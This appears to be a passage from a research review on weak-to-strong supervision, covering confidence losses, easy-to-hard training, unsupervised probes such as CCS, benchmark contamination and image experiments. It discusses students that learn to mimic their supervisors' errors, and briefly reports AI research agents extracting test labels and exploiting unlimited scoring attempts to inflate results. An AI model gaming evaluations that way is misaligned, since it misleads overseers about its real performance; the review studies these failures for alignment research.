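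These results neither confirm nor contradict the figure of nearly 80 percent. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall among Burns and colleagues' models, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. By that estimate, the 8-billion-parameter student was trained with about 60,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The original experiments also showed little benefit in that range.

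EleutherAI's other attempts did no better. In one, the researchers replaced the student's yes/no answer in the target with its exact probability. In another, they trained the student only on items it was unsure about. They also fitted simple classifiers to Llama's internal activations and used them to discard or replace suspicious weak labels, which generally did worse than leaving the labels alone. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the rest of the gap would come from what the ceiling model learned from correct labels, and no elicitation method could close it. The researchers add that their negative results may not hold for larger models.

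### When the student leans the wrong way

The formula treats a student that knows the truth the same way as one that has learned to predict its supervisor. Suppose the right answer in the earlier example is yes, so the supervisor's probability of 0.2 is a mistake. A student that knows the right answer gets a target of 0.80, but one that has learned to predict the supervisor leans towards no and gets a target of 0.05, which trains it to be more confident in the mistake than the supervisor was. This is probably why the loss gave almost no benefit when Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in the prompt.

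Whether the method prevents copying therefore depends largely on what the student has learned by the time its own answers begin to dominate the target. With 1,000 labels, the student would see 100 in the first tenth of training. In the earlier toy calculation, a human simulator that started only 10 bits behind the truth caught up after 23 labels. If a superhuman model represents human judgement as readily, it could already be answering like its labellers when the confidence loss starts to reinforce its answers.

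EleutherAI describes a similar danger in repeated self-training. The researchers had a trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. Accuracy did not consistently improve. They expect that after many rounds the student would settle on whatever rule is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task. Self-training works well if that rule is to report the truth, but if the rule is to report what people believe, self-training removes any remaining evidence of other rules from the data.

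### Training on easy examples

Researchers can keep human mistakes out of the training data by using only examples easy enough for people to label correctly. They hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalization. With no wrong labels in the data, the student gains nothing by learning its supervisor's mistakes.

But correct labels don't rule out a human simulator, as the story of the diamond showed. A simulator would differ from an honest model only on the hard questions, which have no labels. Easy-to-hard generalization can also fail for the simpler reason that skill on easy questions doesn't extend to hard ones, and most experiments have studied that problem.

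Burns and colleagues tested it on chess puzzles. Lichess gives each puzzle an Elo rating, which measures its difficulty by how often people of different strengths solve it. The team finetuned models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff that varied from 800 to 1300, and counted puzzles rated 2000 or more as hard. Across all the test puzzles, the finetuned models beat the same models without finetuning (zero-shot). On the hard puzzles, they did about as well or slightly worse.

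The gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but turned into losses on the hardest puzzles. Copying can't explain those losses, because every label was correct. The ratings are an imperfect guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model. They describe the whole puzzle, but the models only had to find the first move, and a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a model.

The language tasks have no such ratings, so the team rated each item's difficulty by the smallest model that, along with all larger ones, answered it correctly. They then trained models on correct labels for items up to a given difficulty, keeping the amount of data the same. Including harder items generally raised accuracy, so training only on easy items was a handicap even without labelling errors. Still, large models trained on easy items often did well.

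Results looked better when GPT-4 rated how hard the questions were. Students trained on the easiest 30 or 50 percent generalized very well. Burns and colleagues caution that noisy ratings might have caused this by letting some hard questions into the easy set. GPT-4 also tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for small models.

Later work supports the less optimistic reading. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ranked the examples in six datasets by difficulty, based on the answers of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is from which test-takers get it right. Neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty. Models generalized best to examples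 about as hard as those they had trained on, and less well as the difference in difficulty grew.

The pattern held across model sizes and families. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* suggests that several earlier studies overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. This may be partly because finer difficulty groups let researchers test much further from the training data than they can by comparing neighbouring groups.

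The rankings leave out human opinions of difficulty, which makes them more objective but less directly relevant to supervision. Supervision depends on which questions people can label, and some of those may be hard for a model. The finding is still discouraging for supervising superhuman AI, since the questions people most need help with may be much further from their easy examples than anything in these datasets.

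### Looking for the truth without labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no external labels. It relies on the idea that true statements fit together in ways a model can recognise, so a method can search for answers with that structure.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which searches for true/false labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable. Logical consistency means, for example, that "7 + 5 = 12" and "7 + 5 = 13" can't both be labeled true. Mutual predictability means that a model gives each label a high probability when shown the other items with their labels. According to Canavan and colleagues, finetuning on ICM's labels has matched finetuning on correct labels for small training sets.

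*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), an earlier method by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), works on a model's internal activations. Researchers write each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and record the activations for both versions. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and gives each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimises

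$$\left(p^+-(1-p^-)\right)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.01, while with 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25.

Many features other than truth also satisfy these conditions. Suppose a professor in the prompt has said that 7 + 5 is 13. A probe that detects agreement with the professor would answer yes to one version of each claim and no to the other, and could reach a loss of zero. Labels based on the professor's answer would also score well under ICM, because they are logically consistent and easy to predict from one another.

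*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that arbitrary features can meet the consistency condition of CCS. In its experiments, unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, which was not always knowledge. The confidence loss has a similar weakness, since both approaches find what is salient to the model and depend on that being the truth.

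### A stress test with competing features

Canavan and colleagues tested how serious this problem is for a range of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. They argue that standard benchmarks are too easy because few of them contain a feature more salient than truth. They had Meta's Llama 3.1 models, before any post-training, judge claims without first reasoning step by step.

Some of the methods relied on prompts. In *bootstrapped few-shot prompting*, the model labels a set of examples, then labels the set again with some of its own labels included in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues used this method in place of ICM because it needs less compute, after finding that its labels were similarly accurate. Other methods, including CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), trained probes on activations. PCA finds the direction along which the yes and no versions differ most. The easy-to-hard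 probe was trained on correct labels for very simple statements about which of two numbers is larger.

For comparison, the team set two ceilings that used correct labels for the actual task. One was a prompt containing correctly labelled examples, and the other was a probe trained on them. They also included baselines such as a probe pointing in a random direction.

In the maths test, the 8-billion-parameter model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a school problem and had to judge which was better. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Depending on the version of the test, this feature was a professor agreeing with the answer, extra punctuation, or a different tense. In two further tests, each text had two competing features, and only the wording of the prompt indicated which one the model should judge. One test used political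 statements from LIAR, which may be true or false and left- or right-wing. The other used comments on news sites from Civil Comments, which may be toxic or sexually explicit.

| Test | What the methods did |
|---|---|
| Maths, professor agrees with one solution | Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Maths, extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy |
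| Maths, changed tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR, asked whether a statement is correct | All except PCA ensembles tracked political leaning more closely than truth |
| Civil Comments, asked about sexual explicitness | All except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely or more closely |

When the prompts were about political leaning instead, every method correctly tracked it. The methods mostly tracked the same feature whichever question the researchers asked, so they had not simply misread the texts. Canavan and colleagues infer that political leaning is more salient to the model than truth, and a professor's opinion more salient than punctuation or tense. They did not measure salience separately, so this is more an explanation of the results than an independent finding.

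The tests gave these methods at least two advantages. CCS and other unsupervised probes find a direction but don't determine which end of it means "true", so the researchers chose the end that scored better. They also read the activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems. Someone using these methods on questions without known answers could make neither choice.

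### Missing examples and unanswerable questions

Unsupervised methods may also fail when nearly all the examples have the same answer. Before training a probe, researchers subtract the average activation of the "yes" versions from each "yes" activation, and do the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe won't just detect the final word. If every claim in the training set is correct, the "yes" versions are all true and the "no" versions are all false, so this step should also remove the information about truth.

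On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did get significantly worse when every training solution was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data, which the same argument does not predict.

In a more realistic test, the models had to distinguish safe sequences of ten computer commands from sequences that downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It had trained on statements about numbers, so the lack of malware examples did not affect it, and it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached about 0.75 on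 balanced data.

The team also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. To measure this, they calculated the share of the total variation in a method's scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. This share would be 50 percent if the maths and opinion scores had the same distribution, and close to 100 percent if the method gave every opinion the same middling score. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, scoring above 0.8, but the share stayed below 60 percent for every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method.

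The probe trained on correct labels did much better, so the model's activations contained the information needed to separate the two kinds of question. In a summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers explain that some methods had only learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting treated every politically liberal answer as correct.

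### Combining several methods

As a possible improvement, Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes into an *ensemble*, reasoning that if the most salient feature isn't the truth, one of the next most salient might be. They also combined unsupervised methods with easy examples, hoping the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features.

One kind of ensemble used a running vote. Each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half the examples, and negatively otherwise. This can cancel out random errors, but if most probes have learned the professor's opinion, the vote will favour that opinion too. Another kind gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy statements about numbers. A probe that scored 0.9 on those statements would count about 20 times as much as one that scored 0.6. A different method trained a single probe on the CCS loss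 for the hard examples and correct labels for the easy ones.

These combinations inconsistently recovered some of the lost accuracy. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked truth more closely than political leaning on LIAR, but they failed to avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. A published technique for removing distracting features from the activations made no appreciable difference in the maths test with the professor.

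Canavan and colleagues did not test the auxiliary confidence loss or any method that finetunes the model, so their results don't show how a weak-to-strong student would do on these datasets. But they found that a model's most salient answer to a question can be wrong even when it has better information. Their main practical concern is that such failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods precisely where they have no correct labels to reveal that a probe has found the wrong feature.

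### What the automated researchers found

The highest PGRs to date come from the AI agents in the April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues. They raised PGR on chat preferences from 0.23 to 0.97, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Several of their methods extend ideas behind the confidence loss and CCS:

| Method | How it uses the student and the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
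| CCS with evolutionary search | Gives more weight to weak labels that a CCS probe supports, then adjusts the student until its choices are confident and don't depend on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates when the weak supervisor is unreliable and combines each label with the student's own view | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the data whose weak labels fit best with the student's internal representations | 0.75 |
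| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels about which the supervisor is most confident | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trusts labels less if the student finds them hard to learn | 0.62 |

The overlap density method favours weak labels that a simple classifier can predict from the student's representations, but a label that is easy to predict isn't necessarily correct. If the supervisor's mistakes are easy to simulate, the method would tend to keep them. Wen and colleagues did not report a test with such a supervisor.

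The scores are also probably too high. Besides extracting test labels, some agents used their unlimited scoring attempts to train many copies of a model from different random starting points, keep the one that happened to score best, and use it to train the next. On the maths task, one agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers therefore used only chat preferences for the agents' search and kept maths and code to test whether the methods transferred.

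Wen and colleagues transferred two of the methods, changing only their settings. The best one worked on both maths and code, though less well on code. The other worked on maths but failed on code. They attribute this failure to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code.

The production test used the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, with data about which replies people find helpful. A small calculation illustrates how the method works. Suppose that the weak label favours reply A, while the student gives reply B a probability of 0.8. If the method estimates that the supervisor is wrong 40 percent of the time on such items, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of

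$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.73$$

and the method overrules the label. If the student had given B a probability of only 0.52, the result would be about 0.42, and the label would stand.

The model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they only prompted it for a one-word choice between A and B, with no reasoning first. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular datasets and models the agents used to develop them.

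## What had pretraining already taught the strong model?

Pretraining had probably taught the largest students most of what they needed for the language tasks. On a sample of seven of these tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a prompt with five examples often worked about as well as finetuning on correct labels. When a model is that close to its ceiling before it sees any weak labels, those labels may contribute little to a high PGR. According to the pretraining leakage argument, the knowledge people most want from a superhuman model may be much harder to elicit.

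### Demonstrated and latent knowledge

Pretraining text includes people answering science questions, judging excuses and explaining why someone acted as they did. Burns and colleagues therefore say it implicitly contains human supervision.

Pretraining data can help a model with a test in several ways:

- **Test items:** the text may include questions from the test set, perhaps with their answers, so the model can score well by recalling them.
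- **The same task in other words:** someone on a forum may ask which gas plants take in, and someone else may answer. A model that has read the exchange has in effect practised for SciQ, even if it has never seen a SciQ question.
- **People performing the task well:** records of chess games don't mark the best moves, but they show how good players respond to many positions.

Latent knowledge is knowledge that no text states or demonstrates. For example, a model might work out from millions of programs and crash reports which kinds of complicated code fail, without reading a correct review of such code. Burns and colleagues expect superhuman abilities to be mostly latent, because people cannot write down examples of them. A model would have to acquire them through self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Burns and colleagues describe the idea that such abilities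 would be harder to bring out as an intuition.

Developers can try to delete copies of test items from the pretraining data, but they could hardly delete every explanation of school science, and a model trained without them would presumably learn less science. Leakage is therefore a broader problem than contamination, the usual name for test items in the training data.

### Contamination in the benchmarks

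Copies of test items are the easiest kind of leakage to detect. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of internet text to make it searchable for exact matches. They cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its strings appeared in the text. They found non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks. Most of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer.

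OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, two of the benchmarks they searched for, are also among Burns and colleagues' 22 language tasks. Contamination rates range from 10.8 to 30.2 percent for OpenBookQA and are zero for HellaSwag. These figures don't show what GPT-4 had read, because much of the text was crawled from the web in early 2025, after GPT-4's release, and GPT-4's own pretraining data is private. Exact matching also misses paraphrases, so a rate of zero rules out only close copies.

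HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test with four possible answers to each question, also illustrates how a model can benefit from its training without having seen the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared language models trained before and after November 2023. When they took the continuation a model rated most probable as its answer, newer models did no better than older ones with the same pretraining compute. When they listed all four answers and asked the model to pick one, the newer models did much better. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions, since memorised answers should have helped in both versions.

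Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the cause *training on the test task*, which covers any use of knowledge about test tasks during training. Developers may add instructions and question-answering templates to the pretraining text, or choose the text by how much it improves benchmark scores. The paper cites Qwen 1.5 as an example of the first practice and Llama 3 of the second. EleutherAI used models from those two families as supervisor and student, so its replication does not avoid the leakage problem.

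A useful check would be whether PGR is higher on more contaminated tasks. Outsiders cannot check this with the original results, because Burns and colleagues replaced dataset names with numbers in their plots. They could check it with EleutherAI's models, though not on OpenBookQA, where the supervisor, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores.

### What a prompt brings out

To see how much the models could do without finetuning, Burns and colleagues wrote a short instruction for each of seven language tasks. For SciQ, they told the model to expect a science question and an answer, and to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. They tested each model with the instruction alone (zero-shot) and with five correctly labelled examples added (5-shot).

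Most of the models did poorly either way, but accuracy rose sharply among the largest. For these, 5-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. All the models were pretrained on the same dataset, so the small supervisors had seen the same human examples, but they could use them much less when prompted. Burns and colleagues concluded that very large models' relevant knowledge is fairly easy to elicit on tasks like these.

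They then used a weak supervisor to label the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, so the supervisor's mistakes still mattered. But for the largest students, prompting with five weak labels matched and sometimes beat naive finetuning on a whole weakly labeled dataset. Finetuning with the auxiliary confidence loss generally did better still, which suggests that it adds something prompting does not.

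In chess, training on weak labels sometimes made strong models worse at solving puzzles. The pretraining data included records of games between players with Elo ratings of at least 1800, a fairly strong club standard. The records showed the moves people played, whereas solving a puzzle requires finding the best move. Even so, without any finetuning, larger models solved more puzzles than smaller ones. Some strong students with much weaker supervisors ended up solving fewer puzzles than an unfinetuned model of the same size.

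### How a high PGR can hide a small gain

PGR does not register this kind of loss, because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling. Suppose that the four relevant models have the following accuracies, where "untrained" means pretrained but not finetuned:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% |
| Untrained strong model, answering from a prompt | 78% |
| Strong student | 80% |
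| Strong ceiling | 85% |

The student has closed 20 of the 25 points between its supervisor and its ceiling, so PGR is 0.8. But a prompt would have closed 18 of those points with no weak labels at all. Measured from the untrained model, the student's progress is

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{untrained}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{untrained}}=\frac{80-78}{85-78}\approx0.29$$

so training on the weak labels closed only 29 percent of the gap that remained.

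In a task like chess, the supervisor might solve 20 percent of the puzzles, the strong model 45 percent before training on the supervisor's labels and 40 percent after, and the ceiling model 70 percent. PGR would then be 0.4, which looks like a moderate success even though this training lowered the strong model's score by 5 points.

The second ratio is noisier than PGR because its denominator is smaller. In the first example, a one-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 0.04 and the second ratio by 0.14. The second ratio also depends on how well researchers prompt the untrained model. If that model had scored only 55 percent because of a poor prompt, the student would seem to have closed 25 points of a 30-point gap, or 83 percent.

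Recent work on mathematics suggests that an untrained model's score can be far too low for this reason. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had finetuned for reasoning. The finetuned versions appeared to score 27 percentage points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model a brief round of reinforcement learning on the test. They trained each model first on a single problem with a correct answer, then on the remaining problems without answers, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often.

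After this preparation, the gap almost disappeared. The original model evidently had most of the ability already but was unfamiliar with the task. Models did nearly as well on a half of the test that Wang and Heckel had held back, so the gain did not come only from practising on the test questions. One set of models, trained on a stronger teacher's answers, kept a consistent lead, so finetuning can also add ability that this preparation does not bring out.

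Wang and Heckel's result suggests a stricter baseline for weak-to-strong experiments, although they did not study weak supervision. Researchers could compare the student with the same strong model after one labelled example and some practice on unlabelled questions. If the weak labels contribute much, a student trained on thousands of them should outperform this baseline.

Neither baseline measures leakage directly. A high zero-shot score shows that the model's knowledge is easy to elicit, but not whether the model learned it from human demonstrations.

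### Does leakage help prompting more than finetuning?

Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than it helps finetuning. A prompt encourages a model to continue the text as a person plausibly would, which should work best on tasks that people often do in writing. Finetuning encourages the model to output what it has learned, whatever the source. This is one reason they focused on finetuning, which they thought was more likely to remain useful with superhuman models.

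They left the conjecture for future work, and nobody appears to have published a direct test. The best indirect evidence comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who studied 56 models without instruction tuning. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models' 5-shot scores were higher than the older ones' by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K. This lead disappeared after the researchers finetuned all the models on the same large collection of correctly labelled questions.

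Newer models might differ from older ones in ways other than exposure to the task, so the researchers also ran an experiment using only older models. They finetuned a copy of each model on questions similar to the test, which raised 5-shot scores by slightly more than the newer models' usual lead. When they then finetuned the originals and the copies on the same questions, the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. As the conjecture predicts, exposure to a task raised 5-shot scores a great deal but had little effect on scores after thorough finetuning.

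Even a few examples of a task in a model's training data may be enough to improve its performance on that task. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared Meta's LLaMA with two chat models built on it, Vicuna and Alpaca, using a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna's training data contained 33 examples of the task, and its zero- and few-shot performance was 10.6 percent above LLaMA's. Alpaca, whose training data contained no examples, gained 3.1 percent. The two models' training data also differed in other ways, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

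The implications for students trained on weak labels are less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evened out the differences between models by training them on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and 600,000 mathematics problems, all with answers meant to be correct. Their results suggest that leakage raises the untrained model's score a lot but the strong ceiling only a little. The effect on the weak-to-strong student could be anywhere in between. If weak labels are too few or too unreliable to make up for missing exposure, students without leaked examples would do worse, and today's PGRs would be too high.

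Researchers could test this by taking two copies of a pretrained model and training one further on text in which people perform the task. They would then give both copies the same weak labels, first in a prompt and then through finetuning. If the conjecture is right, the extra text would make a bigger difference to the prompted models than to the finetuned ones. The difference between the two finetuned models would show how much leakage inflates weak-to-strong results.

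### Extra reading before the weak labels

Burns and colleagues also tried to make a task more familiar to the student. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to predict online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive. The team applied this idea to the ChatGPT preference data, where naive finetuning had given poor results.

The student first trained to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, including the ones that raters had ranked lowest. This step, called *generative finetuning*, used no weak labels and did not reveal which replies the raters preferred. The student then trained on the weak labels as usual.

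Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the team also applied it to the strong ceiling. PGR also improved when the team applied it to the supervisors. Generative finetuning and stopping training at the best point, which requires correct labels to identify, together brought PGR to about 30 to 40 percent, comparable to the results on the language tasks and chess.

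The improvement may itself involve leakage. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have been trained on replies better than its own. Burns and colleagues point this out and suggest repeating the experiment with replies written only by weaker models. People could give a superhuman model plenty of text about the task, but no superhuman replies. If most of the gain came from the better replies, the method would help such a model much less.

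Still, the student read both good and bad replies without any indication of which was which. This limits how much it could have learned from them about what makes a reply good. Some of the gain may therefore have come from familiarity with the subject matter, which developers could also give a superhuman model.

### Reading the answer from the model's activations

A further way to measure what a model already represents is to train a linear probe on its activations. If a probe can recover the correct answers, the model represents them in a fairly direct form. Burns and colleagues used the activations from the end of the network and averaged the results over some of the language tasks:

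| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on correct labels | 82% |

The original probe scored above the 50 percent that guessing would score but 10 points below full finetuning, so pretraining had made much of the information directly readable, but not all of it. Finetuning on the weak labels before training the probe closed 6 of those 10 points, so this finetuning made the correct answers easier to read even though many of the labels were wrong. The new probe also did noticeably better than the naively finetuned student, so the student's activations contained information that its own answers did not use.

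This is good evidence that weak labels do more than bring out answers the untrained model would have given when prompted. It also resembles an earlier result that Burns and colleagues cite, in which models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

The result is harder to use in practice because the probe needs correct labels. EleutherAI instead trained linear probes on weak labels, using the pretrained Llama student's activations. These probes did poorly on many datasets, though they occasionally beat the finetuned student. EleutherAI did not finetune the model on the weak labels before fitting the probes, so its experiment doesn't show whether the two-step method could work without correct labels.

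The probes also can't show where the knowledge came from. People discuss all of these tasks in writing, so the 72 percent may partly reflect leakage. A linear probe might recover latent knowledge just as easily, or that knowledge might be spread across the model in a form the probe can't recover.

### Is elicitation a flaw or the purpose?

One could object that leakage isn't a flaw, because weak-to-strong training is supposed to bring out what a model already knows. On this view, showing that GPT-4 could already answer science questions only confirms a premise of the experiment, since a superhuman model would also know the answers before people labeled anything.

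Latent knowledge may be harder to elicit than demonstrated knowledge, even if the objection is right that prior knowledge doesn't invalidate a weak-to-strong result. A model that has read thousands of science quizzes has learned both the science and how to give it as an answer, whereas a model with latent knowledge of a program's flaws may never have learned to use that knowledge to judge the program. Weak labels would have to teach it to do so, and today's experiments rarely test whether they can.

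Theoretical work makes the dependence on pretraining more precise. In Awano and Suzuki (2026), *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a task depends on one direction among the *d* dimensions of the input. Pretraining has told the strong model which group of *s* dimensions contains that direction, but not the direction itself. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the student can find it from about

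$$s^{3/2}$$

weak labels, whereas a learner without this knowledge needs at least about *d* examples. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, that is 1,000 labels against 10,000 examples. If pretraining has narrowed the search only to 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives about 32,000, and the guarantee no longer shows any advantage.

In these terms, the dispute is about how small *s* would be for latent knowledge. The theorem requires only that pretraining has organised the relevant knowledge compactly, not that anyone has demonstrated the task. Such organisation might also arise when a model learns something that no person knows. Awano and Suzuki assume it instead of deriving it, and they test their results only on synthetic data. They also assume a very accurate supervisor, and their guarantee does not put the student's error in finding the direction below the supervisor's. The theorem is therefore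 a better explanation of why elicitation can be easy than of why a student outperforms its teacher.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in another simplified setting. There, weak supervision works if pretraining starts the student close enough to the right solution.

Some leakage would also remain with superhuman models, which makes the disanalogy smaller. People write a lot about whether statements are true, whether code is secure and whether someone followed an instruction. A superhuman model trained on such text would have seen these concepts applied to ordinary cases, but would need to apply them to cases that nobody understands. That is a form of easy-to-hard generalization, so the weak results on the hardest chess puzzles are a reason for caution. Even so, the model would have a better starting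 point than if it had seen no human examples of these concepts.

The results across the three task families roughly fit the idea that knowledge is easier to bring out when people have demonstrated it in the pretraining data. PGR was highest on the language tasks, which people often perform in writing, and lowest on the preference data, where the correct answer is a particular labeller's choice between two replies. Chess fits less well, because PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors even though the models had been pretrained on many games between good players. Human examples therefore don't guarantee a good result.

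The task families differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to answer this question. A fairer comparison needs models that never saw the task's labels in pretraining, as in a small vision experiment by Burns and colleagues, or models stopped at different points in pretraining.

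## Does weak supervision work on concepts never labelled in pretraining?

Weak supervision can work without labels in pretraining, at least when the concept is a type of object in a photograph. Burns and colleagues showed this with image models that had learned from pictures alone. There is much less evidence about more abstract concepts. A large study of language models shows that weak-to-strong generalization depends on pretraining, but does not show whether human demonstrations in the pretraining data are responsible. Theorists have proved that a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining.

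### AlexNet as the supervisor

The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The task came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. The students were two models trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels. DINO trains a network to represent different crops of the same picture similarly.

AlexNet labelled ImageNet's validation images. Burns and colleagues used 40,000 of them for training and tested on the remaining 10,000. They left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on each model's features.

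| Strong model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet. The stronger ViT-B/8 gained more points but recovered a smaller share of its gap. With 10,000 test images, chance shifts each accuracy by only about half a point.

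Burns and colleagues concluded that this experiment is free of pretraining leakage, and that strong students can generalize from weak labels when their knowledge of the task is latent. Its PGRs are similar to those of many large students on the language tasks. If leakage had produced most of the gain on language, we might have expected much lower PGRs here, though the two kinds of task differ too much for a precise comparison.

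### How latent was the knowledge?

Human judgement influenced the DINO models' pretraining, even though the models never saw a category name. *DINOv2* (2023), a paper on a successor to the method, lists ImageNet as the pretraining data of a smaller DINO model, ViT-S/8. People built ImageNet category by category, and most of its pictures show the object plainly. So the model learned from pictures that people had chosen to illustrate the categories in the test. Nobody could assemble a similar collection of code flaws that people are unable to recognise.

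Labels also affected the design of such methods. According to *DINOv2*, researchers developed most self-supervised image methods using accuracy on ImageNet's validation set as a debugging signal. This influence is much weaker than training on labels, but it means researchers tended to keep methods that made ImageNet's categories easy to find.

The ceiling may also be too low, because the linear classifiers trained on only about 40 pictures per category. *DINOv2* reports an accuracy of about 79 percent for the features of the smaller ViT-S/8. If ViT-B/8 could match that with more labels, its student would have recovered 7.6 of the roughly 22.4 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, or 34 percent.

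Object categories are probably easier to find than the concepts that matter for supervising superhuman AI. Two photographs of zebras share shapes and textures, and training a model to match crops of the same picture encourages it to represent such features, but two programs with the same security flaw may look nothing alike. The experiment shows that a concept can be easy to elicit without human labels in pretraining, though it may still have to be prominent in the data.

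The experiment also does not address imitation saliency. AlexNet has a different architecture from the students and was trained differently, so a linear classifier on DINO's features may be unable to reproduce many of AlexNet's mistakes. A harder test would use a supervisor that relies on a subset of the student's own features, as in the SciQ experiment with simulatable errors.

### Later image experiments

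Other researchers have confirmed the basic result. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) found weak-to-strong generalization in large image models. Mulgund and Pabbaraju repeated the AlexNet experiment on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, and averaged their results over ten training runs. On ImageNet, their ViT-B/8 student scored higher than the 64.2 percent in the original experiment.

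Only the classifier's training had changed. The new method averaged 100 linear classifiers instead of using one, and reversed the usual comparison between the student's and the supervisor's probabilities. This mainly penalises the student for favouring answers that the supervisor considers unlikely, and penalises it less for ignoring some of the supervisor's alternatives. AlexNet's labels could therefore produce a higher PGR than the original 42 percent.

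In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the same pair of models can fail. They trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then had it label pictures from ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged ImageNet pictures. The DINO ViT-B/8 student was trained on these labels and tested on pictures with the same kind of damage. It did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, but still outperformed AlexNet on undamaged pictures, as before.

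The student's pretraining was the same in both cases, so the gain depended on the supervisor having some familiarity with the pictures it labelled, as well as on the student having useful knowledge of the categories. People supervising a superhuman model would often have to judge unfamiliar material, which could cancel the gain even if the model's latent knowledge were easy to elicit.

Jeon and colleagues noticed that supervisors trained from different random starting points varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Their method, RAVEN, uses several such supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on items where all the supervisors agree. Without this step, the student might give more weight to the supervisor that most resembles its own barely trained classifier.

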